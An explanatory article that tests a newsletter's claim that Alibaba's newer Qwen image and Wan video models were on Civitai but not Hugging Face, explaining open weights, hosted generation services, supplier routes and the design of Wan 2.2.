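# Alibaba's newer Qwen image and Wan video models: on Civitai, not on Hugging Face

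## What was reported in April 2026

Qwen and Wan are two families of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. Qwen began with language models and has included an image generator, Qwen-Image, since August 2025. Wan makes video and, in some versions, still images. Alibaba used to let anyone download the main models in both families. On 9 April, Jordamøn (2026) wrote in *The open-source runway*, published in a small newsletter called AI Central, that newer Qwen image and Wan video releases were appearing on Civitai, a commercial site for AI-generated pictures and video, but were missing from Hugging Face, the main public site for downloading models.

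AI Central runs on Substack, a platform for paid newsletters, and its copyright line names a company called Infogalactic AG. Reletter's directory entry for *AI Central* lists three writers, Vox Day, Jon Del Arroz and Jordamøn. Vox Day is the pen name of Theodore Beale, an American writer and publisher who launched an online encyclopedia, also called Infogalactic, in 2017. According to the directory, the newsletter has tens of paying subscribers. Its recent issues mix AI commentary with serial fiction. Only the first part of the April post is free to read.

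No other outlet seems to have made the same observation independently, though several covered Alibaba that week. Ding (2026), in *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*, reported for Bloomberg on 2 April that the company had released three proprietary models in three days. Chang, in *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* for the Taiwanese technology paper DigiTimes, identified them as Wan2.7-Image, Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus. *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, a commentary in the newsletter ChinaTalk, grouped the two Qwen models with closed models from other Chinese companies. None of these pieces mentions Civitai. The claim that Alibaba was closing models therefore has good independent support, but Jordamøn is the only source for the contrast between Civitai and Hugging Face.

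### The claim and the sentence that undercuts it

Jordamøn reports that the newer models are on Civitai but not on Hugging Face, and attributes this to "a shift in distribution strategy at Alibaba". Nearly all the evidence in the free part concerns the shift. By this account, Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, was the first major Alibaba model to launch without downloadable files. Later flagships, each the most capable general model in its family at the time, were also available only through Alibaba's API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers, usually for a fee. Wan changed in the same way. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 came with files on Hugging Face, but 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 did not. More than 100 developers upvoted a request on GitHub, the code-sharing site, asking whether Alibaba would release Wan 2.5.

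This would explain why the models are not on Hugging Face. If Alibaba keeps the files to itself, nobody can post them there. But it makes it harder to explain why the models are on Civitai, which would also need to get them from somewhere.

Further down, Jordamøn writes that the original Qwen-Image is still on Hugging Face, that the newer models are closed, and that Civitai and similar sites offer "community fine-tunes and quantizations" of the older weights. These are versions that hobbyists and small developers have adapted or compressed from files Alibaba published earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the opening sentence, where Jordamøn says the newer releases themselves are on Civitai. In the free part, Jordamøn names no Civitai listing that would show which description is right.

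The opening sentence could still be true if "on Civitai" means that visitors can use a model there. Civitai has its own tool for making images and videos, the Civitai generator, which users pay for with the site's credit, Buzz. A website can offer a model in such a tool without having the model's files, by sending each request to the company that has them. Wan 2.5 could therefore have been on Civitai in April 2026 even though nobody outside Alibaba had a copy. Jordamøn's later sentence would then be true only of the models that users can download.

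It is also possible that the later sentence is right and the opening one is careless. People adapt models long after their release, so a file that someone uploaded in March 2026 under the name Wan may look like a newer Wan release when it is Wan 2.2 with extra training. In that case, Civitai had no Alibaba model that was missing from Hugging Face, and the contrast between the sites comes from mistaking adaptations of old models for new ones.

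According to Jordamøn, Alibaba launched the new models exclusively through its API. The opening therefore can't mean that Alibaba had switched from posting its files on Hugging Face to posting them on Civitai, though many readers probably took it that way.

The "image-generation upgrade" that Jordamøn lists among the week's closed models was Wan2.7-Image, as Chang reported. It is easy to mistake for a new Qwen-Image because Jordamøn mentions it again in the paragraph about Qwen-Image. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7 Redefining Personalized and Precision Image Creation*, the company offered the model through Model Studio, its platform for developers, and through Wan's own website. Wan2.7-Image is therefore not evidence that newer Qwen image models lack downloads, which has to be checked against Qwen-Image's own successors.

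Jordamøn also cites Alibaba's assurance that it will keep releasing open models in "developer-friendly sizes". Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* makes that promise for "selected Qwen3.6 models". Qwen3.6 is a general-purpose family, so the promise did not cover Wan or Qwen-Image.

### Weights, and what a download allows

The files at issue are weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, defines weights more exactly as the learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture to produce an output from a given input. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, which a fairly short program can carry out, but the weights take up far more space. Willison (2025), in *Qwen-Image*, noted on the day of that model's release that it had 20 billion parameters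 and a 53.97-gigabyte folder on Hugging Face.

Qwen-Image and Wan are both diffusion models in the broad sense, which make pictures out of noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to existing images, and the network learns to estimate what to remove to get back towards the original. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network many times. Each pass removes a little noise, guided by the user's text, until a clear image is left. For video, the program processes the frames of a clip together, which helps to keep a face or a moving object consistent from one frame to the next. Wan 2.2 uses a close variant, flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to picture. *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the model's design separates noisy inputs from less noisy ones, so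 that different parts of the model can specialise in the early and late passes.

Each of those passes needs the weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computer or a rented one, without paying Alibaba for each picture or sending it the text they type. They can also change the model. Training it further on new data produces a fine-tune, a new model with altered weights. It is cheaper to train a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts the model to a style, a subject or a kind of motion without changing the original weights.

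Quantization instead makes a model smaller by storing each number at lower precision, so that it fits on smaller hardware. At two bytes per number, Qwen-Image's 20 billion parameters take up about 40 gigabytes (most of the rest of the folder is the language model that processes the prompt). At one byte they take up about 20 gigabytes, and a good gaming computer can run the model, usually with some loss of quality. Quantization adds no new abilities, so a compressed copy posted in 2026 may still be the 2025 model.

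An API customer sends text to a server and gets back only a picture or clip. The server's owner sets the price, decides which requests to refuse and can withdraw the model at any time. The customer can make a fine-tune or a LoRA only if the owner sells that as a service, and cannot make a quantized copy at all. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through an API or another hosted service. Ding describes the April releases as closed because developers cannot download the code or adapt the technology. Ding is right about the effect, but for these models the weights matter more than the code.

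However, a model offered through a hosted service can also have public weights. The reviewer in VentureBeat's *Qwen Image is a powerful open source new AI image generator* tried the first Qwen-Image on Alibaba's Qwen Chat website, while its weights were on Hugging Face for any company to adopt free of charge. Finding a model in a web tool such as Civitai's therefore shows that somebody has the weights, but not whether the public does.

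### Three sites with different jobs

Jordamøn calls Civitai commercial, which is true, but Hugging Face is also a company and sells subscriptions and computing. The two sites differ mostly in the material they host. On Hugging Face, developers of all kinds of models publish their original releases under their own accounts, with a licence and a page of documentation, and other people post adapted versions. Alibaba still uses the site. In December 2026, the Qwen team's *Collections* page there showed newly posted weights for Qwen4. If the newer image and video models were missing in April, Alibaba was deciding model by model what to post there.

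ModelScope is Alibaba's own site for sharing models, comparable to Hugging Face but much less familiar outside China. A model missing from Hugging Face could still be open to download from ModelScope, so a claim that Alibaba withheld a model's weights should be checked against both sites. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Modell-News* that the Qwen team put the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1 on both when it released the model in September 2026.

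Civitai, founded in 2022 in the United States, specialises in images and video. Its Hugging Face profile describes its purpose as "making it easy for people to share and rate custom models" and add-ons for Stable Diffusion, an earlier open image generator. Most of what users upload is therefore adapted from an existing model, such as a fine-tune that draws in a certain style or a LoRA for one cartoon character. Civitai added its own generation service to this library as a paid feature, and a model can be in one without being in the other. Civitai has also posted its own quantized Qwen models on Hugging Face, so the two companies' stocks of files are not separate.

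### Open source, open weights and free to use

Much of the coverage of Alibaba's change of course, including Jordamøn's, Chang's and ChinaTalk's, uses "open source" for any model that people can download. This loose usage hides two differences that matter for Qwen and Wan.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, reserves the term "open source AI" for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. To qualify, the developer has to publish the weights and the training code, and has to release the training data or, where the law does not allow that, describe it in detail. With open weights alone, people can run and adapt a model, but they cannot repeat its training or find out which pictures and films were used.

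Wan 2.2 has open weights but is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* entry records weights on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. The index's reviewers found no explicit description of the data sources. The public code repository has no training code, and the documentation covers how to use the model and how it is built, with little about training. Alibaba therefore gave up an open-weight practice when it withheld the weights of later versions, since Wan 2.2 had never been open source in the strict sense.

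The other difference is between being able to download a model and being allowed to use it. Anyone can download Qwen-Image-2.1, but according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models* (2026), it comes under a research licence, and commercial users need a separate licence from Qwen. TechNode calls the same release open source in the headline of *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). Cornelißen, who writes for developers and designers, presents it as a strong image model that one is not allowed to deploy. That is fair for a company without a separate licence but too strong for a researcher.

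Once these terms are distinguished, Jordamøn's report can be checked. The first question is whether Civitai's paid generator was running the newer Alibaba models in the spring of 2026, or whether users were only sharing adaptations of older ones. The second is for which Wan and Qwen image releases Alibaba withheld the weights, from ModelScope as well as from Hugging Face. If the strategy did change, the remaining questions are why Alibaba changed it and how the missing weights affected the people who used these models and anyone trying to prevent their misuse.

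## How a model gets onto Civitai

An Alibaba model can reach Civitai in two ways. In the file route, Alibaba publishes the weights and someone uploads a copy to Civitai's library. In the service route, Civitai sends its customers' requests to a company that already runs the model, so Civitai never handles the weights. The service route works for any model whose owner sells access to it, even if the weights aren't public.

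### The file route

Alibaba put the weights of Qwen-Image on Hugging Face on 4 August 2025. A model of this size usually comes as a set of files arranged for programmers. Many hobbyists use ComfyUI, a free program in which they connect boxes on a screen to set out the steps for making a picture or video. Somebody has to repackage the weights for these users, which means rearranging the files without any further training. The group behind ComfyUI has published a repackaged version on Hugging Face, Comfy-Org's *Qwen-Image_ComfyUI*.

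A Civitai moderator with the username theally put up the site's Qwen-Image page on 13 August, nine days after the model's release, listing the licence as Apache 2.0 and linking to the originals on Hugging Face. Nothing on the page suggests that Alibaba was involved. But the description is the company's own announcement, which begins "We are thrilled to release Qwen-Image", so a visitor who overlooks the moderator's name could easily think that Alibaba posted it. The page also says it was updated on 12 February 2026, which could make a 2025 model look new.

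The moderator added a page for Wan 2.2 the next day. Its main purpose, as theally explained in *Wan Video 2.2* (2025), was to host "the files used by Wan Video in the Civitai Generator", and other copies may already have been on the site. The page's files were also a ComfyUI repackaging, with a link to the originals. Diffus, another site for AI images, has the same notice on its copy of the entry for the larger text-to-video version. For Wan 2.2, then, the library and the generator shared one set of weights, which visitors could download or pay Civitai to run.

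Once the files are released, users start to build on them. *Recipes*, Civitai's developer documentation index, lists a service that trains LoRAs on a customer's own clips for 3,000 Buzz by default. For Wan, it covers only versions 2.1 and 2.2, which both have public weights. Customers can then use the finished LoRA in the generator. According to Civitai's *Qwen image generation*, the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image runs on machines that Civitai controls, and customers can add several LoRAs to a request and set the strength of each. A plain 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image costs about 18 Buzz.

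Other users compress the files. PromptHero's *Qwen-Image-2512*, a copied description of the model's December 2025 update, links to the original on Hugging Face and to a version on Civitai in GGUF, a file format used mostly for quantized models. Civitai also offers the update in its generator. At least one fairly recent Qwen image model was therefore on both sites, contrary to the pattern Jordamøn reported.

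Some files in Civitai's library don't work in its generator. In September 2026 Civitai began to let paying members load almost any complete model from the library into the generator, as long as the generator already ran the model it was based on. Qwen models were an exception. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the site's weekly updates, lists a correction from the following week because the site had been offering Qwen models for loading "even though the generator can't use them". People could download someone else's fine-tune of Qwen-Image from Civitai but had to run it elsewhere.

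### The service route

*WAN video generation* describes how Civitai handles a request for one of the newer video models. The customer chooses a version of Wan, types a prompt, and sets the resolution and length of the clip. Civitai can quote the price in Buzz before the job starts. Its software checks that the chosen version accepts those settings, then forwards the request to an outside supplier. For Wan 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7, the supplier is fal, which runs image and video models for other companies' websites and apps.

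When the clip is ready, Civitai gives the customer a link to a single video file, while the model's weights stay with the supplier throughout. The link expires after a few minutes, but the customer can request a new one, and Civitai advises saving a copy of any clip needed for longer. A five-second clip at 720p costs about 650 Buzz with Wan 2.6 or 2.7, and about 1,000 with Wan 2.5.

Fal may not have them either. Its guide to Wan 2.6 describes three services, which make video from text, a still image or reference clips. Fal could provide these from a licensed copy or by forwarding each request to Alibaba, and a Civitai customer would see no difference.

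Open models can also come through the service route. Civitai runs Wan 2.2 on its own machines, where customers can add LoRAs, but it also sends requests for the model to fal. It tells developers that its own machines are noticeably more expensive per second. MiniMax H3, a video model from another Chinese company, is also available both ways. MiniMax runs one version, and Civitai runs another from the public weights at a lower resolution.

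Civitai runs some Qwen models itself but sends requests for Qwen-Image-2.0, 2.0 Pro and 3.0 Pro straight to Alibaba's Model Studio, a route it recommends to anyone who wants "a model Civitai doesn't host itself". These three models don't accept LoRAs. An image costs 45.5 Buzz with Qwen-Image-2.0 and 97.5 with either Pro model, compared with about 30 for a standard 1,328 by 1,328 pixel image from the older Qwen-Image. Civitai used to send some Qwen-Image-2.0 requests to fal. When it moved them to Alibaba, it kept the price and request format the same, so a developer could have kept using the option labelled "fal" without knowing that Alibaba was now the supplier.

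A site that relies on a supplier for a model also loses the model when the supplier stops offering it. In October 2026, Releasebot recorded that Civitai had removed Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, because OpenAI had shut down the API. Five older Qwen options that ran through Alibaba also stopped working that month, and anyone who requested one got an error message with the name of a replacement.

Someone browsing Civitai could easily miss all this. The site marks some models in its generator as ready to use, including those from outside suppliers, because, according to one update, "they never need a download". Civitai's documentation also introduces Wan as "Alibaba's open video-generation model family" at the top of a page that covers Wan 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7, which are closed.

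Civitai's *WAN image generation*, the matching page for still pictures, includes a LoRA setting for Wan 2.5 and 2.7. It is unclear which LoRAs anyone could use with it, because Civitai's own trainer supports Wan only up to 2.2.

### Wan 3.0 and Qwen-Image-2.1

Civitai announced in its update for 22 to 29 August 2026 that Wan Video 3.0, "Alibaba's newest video model", was in its generator. Customers could make clips of 2 to 30 seconds from text or a still image, at resolutions from 480p to 1080p. Alibaba had not published the weights, so nobody could have uploaded them, and the model must have come through the service route.

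Civitai doesn't name the supplier of Wan 3.0 in the announcement. Its documentation index lists four suppliers for the Wan family: fal, Alibaba and two set-ups on Civitai's own machines. A more detailed page, which covers versions 2.1 to 2.7 but not 3.0, doesn't list Alibaba. Alibaba therefore most likely supplies Wan 3.0 itself, although the index doesn't match suppliers to versions.

Qwen-Image-2.1 was slower to reach Civitai, even though its weights were on Hugging Face and ModelScope from September. In its update for 19 to 25 September, Civitai said the model page was already up but listed the model as "in testing", which meant that only a limited group could generate with it. It was still in testing on 23 October. It doesn't appear in the weekly updates from then until 20 November, so it is unclear whether Civitai ever opened it to everyone.

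For several weeks, then, most customers could generate with a model that nobody outside Alibaba's circle of suppliers could download, but not with Qwen-Image-2.1, whose weights were public. Whether a model is in Civitai's generator therefore doesn't show whether its weights are public. Civitai gave no reason for the delay, but it may have been the work involved. When another company runs a model, Civitai only has to connect to it, but to run Qwen-Image-2.1 itself, it would have to prepare its own machines and software. The licence could also have been a problem, since commercial users of Qwen-Image-2.1 need separate permission from Qwen and Civitai charges for each image.

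### What was on Civitai by 9 April

Jordamøn's newer releases could be Wan 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7, and Qwen-Image-2.0. Alibaba had not published weights for any of them by 9 April, so they could not have been on Civitai as downloadable files. If they were on Civitai, they were offered as a paid service.

All four appear in Civitai's documentation, but the site doesn't say when it added them. The page on Qwen images mentions a change on 9 October 2026, so its present wording is at least six months too late to show when Civitai added the models. The page on Wan video calls 2.7 the current flagship and leaves out 3.0, which suggests that Civitai wrote it between April and August. The weekly updates that Releasebot has collected start in mid-August.

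| Model | Supplier, according to Civitai | Was it on Civitai by 9 April 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.5 | fal | Probably, but no dated record |
| Wan 2.6 | fal | Probably, but no dated record |
| Wan 2.7 | fal | Possibly; Alibaba had only just launched it |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | fal at first, later Alibaba | Possibly; no dated record |

So we cannot tell which of these models Civitai offered on the day of the post. Wan 2.5 and 2.6 are the most likely, since Alibaba had launched them in 2025. Civitai still recommended 2.6 as the default after adding 2.7, which makes sense if 2.6 was already well established on the site.

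Qwen Cloud (2026), the change log of an Alibaba service for developers, dates Wan 2.7's still-image models to 1 April and lists its video models in a later entry, above one from 2 April. RunDiffusion (2026), which rents out image and video tools online, announced on 8 April that it offered both. A reseller could evidently add Wan 2.7 within days, and Civitai may have done so too, but no dated evidence confirms it.

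Jordamøn was therefore probably right that people could use some newer Wan models on Civitai. But the comparison with Hugging Face is flawed because it sets a paid tool on Civitai against Hugging Face's library of files. Comparing the two sites' libraries would have shown no difference, because nobody could download Wan 2.5 from either.

There is also no sign that Alibaba chose Civitai as an outlet. Civitai got the three Wan versions through fal, so it may not have dealt with Alibaba at all for those. It later sent Qwen requests directly to Alibaba, but that doesn't require a special agreement. Alibaba Cloud's *Model Studio* offers its models, including Wan, to developers in general for use in their own applications. Invoke's *Alibaba Cloud DashScope*, a set of instructions for an image-making program, lists only a few steps. Users sign in to Model Studio, switch on the models they want,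 create a key and paste it into a settings file. The program can then request pictures from Qwen Image and Wan 2.6.

Neither Civitai's documentation nor its weekly updates from August to November mention a deal with Alibaba, though a company as large as Civitai may well have negotiated its own terms. Civitai calls its outside suppliers "partners", including the supplier of Nano Banana, a Google image model, so the word seems to mean little more than a company that runs a model for Civitai's customers.

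### Other sites with the same models

Several other companies sold the models that Jordamøn noticed on Civitai. RunDiffusion had Wan 2.7 for both images and video the day before the post. Cloudflare, which mainly provides website security and delivery, sells to software developers rather than hobbyists. It offers the version of Wan 2.7 that turns a still image into a clip of 2 to 15 seconds (*Wan 2.7 I2V*). Cloudflare's *Wan 2.6 Image* labels Alibaba's model "Proxied", which here means that Cloudflare forwards the request instead of running the model itself.

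Runware advertises the Wan and Qwen families through a single API, with discounts on two grades of Wan 3.0 (*Alibaba*). Freepik, a site best known for stock pictures, offers Wan 2.5 on every plan (*Wan 2.5*). Beeble added Wan 3.0, Alibaba's new video model, to a set of film-editing tools on 1 September 2026, a few days after Civitai added it (*Wan 3.0*, 2026). Beeble listed the same 30-second maximum length and 480p to 1080p range as Civitai, as one would expect if both companies were selling access to the same service.

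Someone who had looked at these sites instead of Civitai could have written much the same sentence about them. Civitai was one of many sites that offered the models, but it was where people who make AI pictures as a hobby were most likely to come across them. It also hosted the older Wan and Qwen files, while the other companies' pages promoted a service. These differences probably explain why Jordamøn compared Civitai, and not Freepik or Cloudflare, with Hugging Face.

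### Closed models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores a model's weights in a public folder called a repository. The developer of a closed model usually has no reason to create one, but the model's name can still appear on the site in several ways.

Hugging Face lets people publish small web applications, called Spaces, that can send requests to an outside server. Alibaba's demo of Wan 2.1 works this way. A user who copied it got an error message about an invalid key. In the exchange under deeduckme's *how to generate api key by duplicating the space ?*, Alibaba's Wan team replied that a copy needs a key from DashScope, the company's API service. The code for the Wan2.2-Animate demo on Hugging Face sends requests to the same service and waits five seconds between checks on whether the clip is ready.

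Both of those models have public weights, but the same arrangement also works for models without them. WaveSpeed, a company that runs models for others, has demos on Hugging Face for Wan and for two closed video models, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo. A visitor could therefore use a closed model on Hugging Face much as on Civitai, though through a third party's demo rather than the site's main catalogue.

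Hugging Face also has a closer equivalent of Civitai's service route. Outside companies, called inference providers, can run a model for visitors who don't want to download it. However, Hugging Face's *How to be registered as an inference provider on the Hub?* requires each provider to link the models it runs to models on the Hub, Hugging Face's own library. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation* therefore tells developers to find a model's providers through its Hub entry. If Alibaba publishes no repository for Wan 2.7, a provider normally has nothing to link its service to. Civitai has no such rule and can add a closed model to its generator as soon as it has a supplier. This difference would produce the contrast in Jordamøn's report even if Alibaba treated both sites the same way.

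Some Hugging Face repositories contain no weights. The *Seedance API* repository, for example, gives instructions for using a closed video model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, through a paid service. It includes the warning "This repository does not host weights." Someone who finds a model by searching Hugging Face still has to open the repository's list of files to see whether it includes the weights.

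Research papers also cause false hits. Hugging Face gives papers their own pages and links them to any models whose descriptions cite them. The page for the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) has no linked model. One reader asked there whether Alibaba would ever open-source the model. Another put the chance at "50/50", reasoning that Alibaba had published a report without weights for Qwen3.5-Omni and weights without a report for Qwen3.5.

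## Which Wan video models can be downloaded

Alibaba has published the weights of two main versions of Wan, 2.1 and 2.2. It released the four later main versions only as hosted services. In the summer of 2026, however, it published the weights of two other Wan models, one for dance videos and one for animating characters.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Weights | Licence for the weights | Where Alibaba offered it |
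|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 26 February 2025 | 14 billion; 1.3 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Hugging Face, ModelScope |
| Wan 2.2 | 28 July 2025 | 27 billion (14 billion active per step); 5 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Hugging Face, ModelScope |
| Wan 2.5 | By 24 September 2025, as a preview | Not announced | No | None | Model Studio, Wan website |
| Wan 2.6 | 16 December 2025 | Not announced | No | None | Model Studio, Wan website |
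| Wan 2.7 (video) | About 3 April 2026 | Not announced | No | None | Model Studio, Wan website |
| Wan-Dancer | 13 or 17 July 2026 | 14 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Hugging Face, ModelScope |
| Wan 3.0 | 6 August 2026, as a public beta | Not announced | No | None | Model Studio, Wan website, Qwen apps |
| Wan2.2-Animate-2 | 7 August 2026 | 14 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 | Hugging Face |

### Wan 2.1 and 2.2

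Alibaba (2025) announced the weights for four Wan 2.1 models on 26 February 2025. Two made video from text, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 1.3 billion. The other two, each with 14 billion, could start from a still image and worked at 480p or 720p. Alibaba recommended the smallest model to researchers and developers, and said it could make a five-second 480p clip on a standard laptop in about four minutes. It named no licence in the announcement, but Jordamøn gives Apache 2.0 for both Wan 2.1 and 2.2. A month later, the Wan team wrote in its technical report that it was opening the entire series, "including source code and all models".

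Alibaba says it had unveiled Wan 2.1 earlier that year, so the weights came out up to eight weeks after the model. If a later version had no download on launch day, that did not necessarily mean Alibaba would never publish one.

In May 2025, Alibaba released the weights of Wan2.1-VACE, which can create and edit video. Alibaba Cloud (2025) counted over 5.4 million downloads of the Wan 2.1 models on Hugging Face and ModelScope by late July.

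Alibaba Cloud gave that figure on 29 July, when it announced Wan 2.2. *Wan2.2 T2V A14B*, the model's page on Alibaba's own Hugging Face account, Wan-AI, dates the release of the weights to 28 July and gives the licence as Apache 2.0. This time there were three models: one for text, one for still images, and a smaller one that accepts both. Alibaba later added specialised versions, including one driven by speech. It released the weights for the last of these, Wan2.2-Animate-14B, on 19 September 2025, according to a copy of the project's README on PyPI, a site for Python software. Wan 2.5 was in the news five days later.

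### The design of Wan 2.2

Wan 2.2 is the latest main version whose weights are known to be public, so anyone who adapts Wan today starts from its design. Its main new idea is based on how a diffusion model's task changes as noise is removed.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-Dancer*, the paper on the dance model, give the formula for adding noise to a training clip, following the method of Wan's earlier image-to-video model:

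$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1 - t)\,x_0$$

Here $x_1$ is the clip, $x_0$ is noise, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network receives the mixture $x_t$ and predicts $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the clip. When $t$ is close to 0, the input is nearly all noise, so the network can determine little more than the position and motion of large shapes. The scene is already visible by the time $t$ is close to 1, and the network mostly fills in texture and edges.

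In Wan 2.1, one network did all of this. Wan 2.2's two larger models each have two networks, which Alibaba calls experts. The high-noise expert handles the early steps and lays out the scene, then the low-noise expert refines the details. Each has about 14 billion parameters, and together they have about 27 billion after rounding. Only one expert runs at each step, so a step takes about as much computing as a single 14-billion-parameter model would. Alibaba Cloud advertises a reduction of up to 50%, but that must be relative to a model that used all 27 billion parameters at every step, not to Wan 2.1, whose larger models also had 14 billion.

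The name for this design, mixture of experts, comes from language models, where a small extra network often selects the expert that processes each piece of text. Wan 2.2 doesn't need that network because it selects the expert based on the amount of noise. The program tracks the signal-to-noise ratio, which starts at its minimum and rises as the picture clears. Wan-AI puts the changeover at "half" of that minimum, which makes no sense literally because the ratio never falls below its starting point. *Mixture of Video Experts* gives a more plausible reading, in which the low-noise expert takes over once the proportion of noise has fallen by half.

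Wan-AI tested the idea by comparing Wan 2.1 alone, Wan 2.1 with each of the new experts in turn, and the two new experts together. The two new experts together had the lowest validation loss, meaning the smallest error on clips kept out of training. That supports the design, but some of the improvement could come from extra data, because Alibaba also trained Wan 2.2 on 65.6% more images and 83.2% more videos than Wan 2.1.

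Having two experts saves computing but not storage, since the user needs both files. In its basic instructions for the larger text-to-video model, Wan-AI calls for a graphics card with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming computer has. Wan-AI's *Wan2.2 TI2V 5B*, the version for consumer cards, has a single network with 5 billion parameters. It saves computing mainly by compressing the video before the network processes it.

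The compression works in two stages. An encoder first turns each block of 4 frames by 16 by 16 pixels into one position in a smaller grid. The program then groups those positions into two-by-two squares, so each unit the network processes covers 4 frames and 32 by 32 pixels. A five-second clip of 1,280 by 704 pixels at 24 frames a second contains about 108 million pixels, which the network processes as about 26,000 units. Wan-AI says one consumer graphics card can generate such a clip in under nine minutes.

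The larger models could compete with closed ones when they came out, according to Wan-Bench 2.0, a test that Alibaba designed. The text-to-video model scored 85.3 for aesthetic quality, just ahead of the 84.3 for Seedance 1.0, ByteDance's closed model, but it was well behind on video fidelity, at 73.7 to Seedance's 81.8. *Mixture of Video Experts* notes that Alibaba had not described the test's categories or units, so we can learn very little from a one-point lead.

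### What the closed versions added

Alibaba presented Wan 2.5 at Apsara, its annual cloud conference, in September 2025. The launch had happened by 24 September, the date of Fintech News Hong Kong's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils New AI Models and Upgrades at Apsara 2025* (2025). In its own summary on 29 September, Alibaba (2025) directed business customers to Model Studio. It called the model a preview and still used that label on 11 November, when it held an online event titled *Commercial Launch of Wan2.5-Preview* (2025).

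Wan 2.5's main addition was sound. It makes ten-second clips at 1080p with voices, music and sound effects, while Wan 2.2 makes silent clips of about five seconds at up to 720p. The Decoder's *Alibabas Wan2.5-Preview lets users turn photos and text prompts into videos* found the results uneven. In Alibaba's own demonstration, the drumming and music were often out of sync with the picture, and faces changed within a clip. The article also reported that Wan 2.5 was not open source and that Alibaba had published no technical report.

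ComfyUI users could run Wan 2.5 but not download it. *Wan 2.5 (preview) Partner Nodes in ComfyUI* lists the model among the partner nodes, the boxes that connect to an outside company's service. The model therefore didn't run on the user's own computer, though someone who saw "Wan Text to Video" in the program's menu could easily think it did. In the same post, ComfyUI called the preview unfinished and looked forward to an official release, so a user could reasonably have expected weights to follow.

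Alibaba instead moved on to Wan 2.6, which Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced on 16 December. The maximum video length rose to 15 seconds, and one prompt could produce several consistent shots. A new reference-to-video model let users upload a clip of a person, animal or object and place the subject in new scenes. For people, it could copy the voice as well as the appearance. Alibaba offered the series through Model Studio and the Wan website, but not as a download, and planned to add it to the Qwen app.

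The company's announcement of the next version, *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7-Video to Elevate Creators from Executors to Directors*, is undated but says the video models came days after Wan2.7-Image. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported the release on 3 April 2026. Wan 2.7 kept the 15-second limit and added much more control. Users could describe a change to a finished video in ordinary language, such as a different line of dialogue or camera movement, and the model would adjust the lips to match new words. They could also specify the final frame and keep up to five characters consistent across videos. Alibaba again named only Model Studio, its Wan website and the Qwen app as places to use the model.

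Wan 3.0 entered public beta on 6 August 2026, according to 叶's *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026) in National Business Daily. It doubled the maximum video length to 30 seconds and accepted documents as well as pictures and sound, so a user could turn a slide deck or spreadsheet into a video. 凤凰网科技's *阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型* (2026) lists where the beta opened that day, all Alibaba's own sites and apps. The API was to follow.

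Alibaba launched Wan 3.0 more widely on Monday 24 August. Sources give two dates for the model because the beta started earlier, for which eWeek's *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents* cites Reuters. The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn* reported that the weights were closed and that Wan 2.2 was the last flagship video model Alibaba released openly. It also noted that nobody had yet tested Wan 3.0 independently, so the claims about its quality were Alibaba's.

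Open Wan models already had some of these features. Wan2.1-VACE could edit video, and Wan2.2-Animate could transfer movement to a new character. But no open Wan model made picture and sound together, and the standard open-model clip stayed at five seconds while the limit for closed models rose from 10 to 30 seconds.

### The request for Wan 2.5

Jordamøn is the only source for the GitHub request for the Wan 2.5 weights, and there is no record of Alibaba promising anything in reply. The Decoder reported soon after the launch that the company had not responded to requests to release the code and that there were "no signs this will change".

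AI Productivity's *Alibaba Reaffirms Open-Source Commitment for Qwen and Wan Model Lines* suggests that Alibaba did answer, at least in general terms. It reports that the company publicly confirmed it would keep opening new versions of both families. The article has no date and does not quote the statement, so it is hard to give it much weight. In the Apsara summary, where Alibaba introduced Wan 2.5, the head of its cloud business, Eddie Wu, said "We remain committed to open-sourcing Qwen" but did not mention Wan.

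If Alibaba did make the wider promise, it could still claim to have kept it, because new Wan models with weights came out in 2026. However, they were not the ones the developers on GitHub had asked for.

### The specialised models that came with weights

Wan-Dancer makes a dance video from a piece of music, a picture of the dancer and a short text. Most video models can't keep a scene consistent for more than 5 to 15 seconds, so Huang and colleagues split the task into two stages. The model first processes the whole piece of music and produces 38 keyframes spread across it, which set the overall choreography. It then fills in the movement around each keyframe in segments of 149 frames, or about five seconds. Because the keyframes already exist, the model can make all the segments at the same time and join them afterwards. The paper shows results of up to 160 seconds at 720p.

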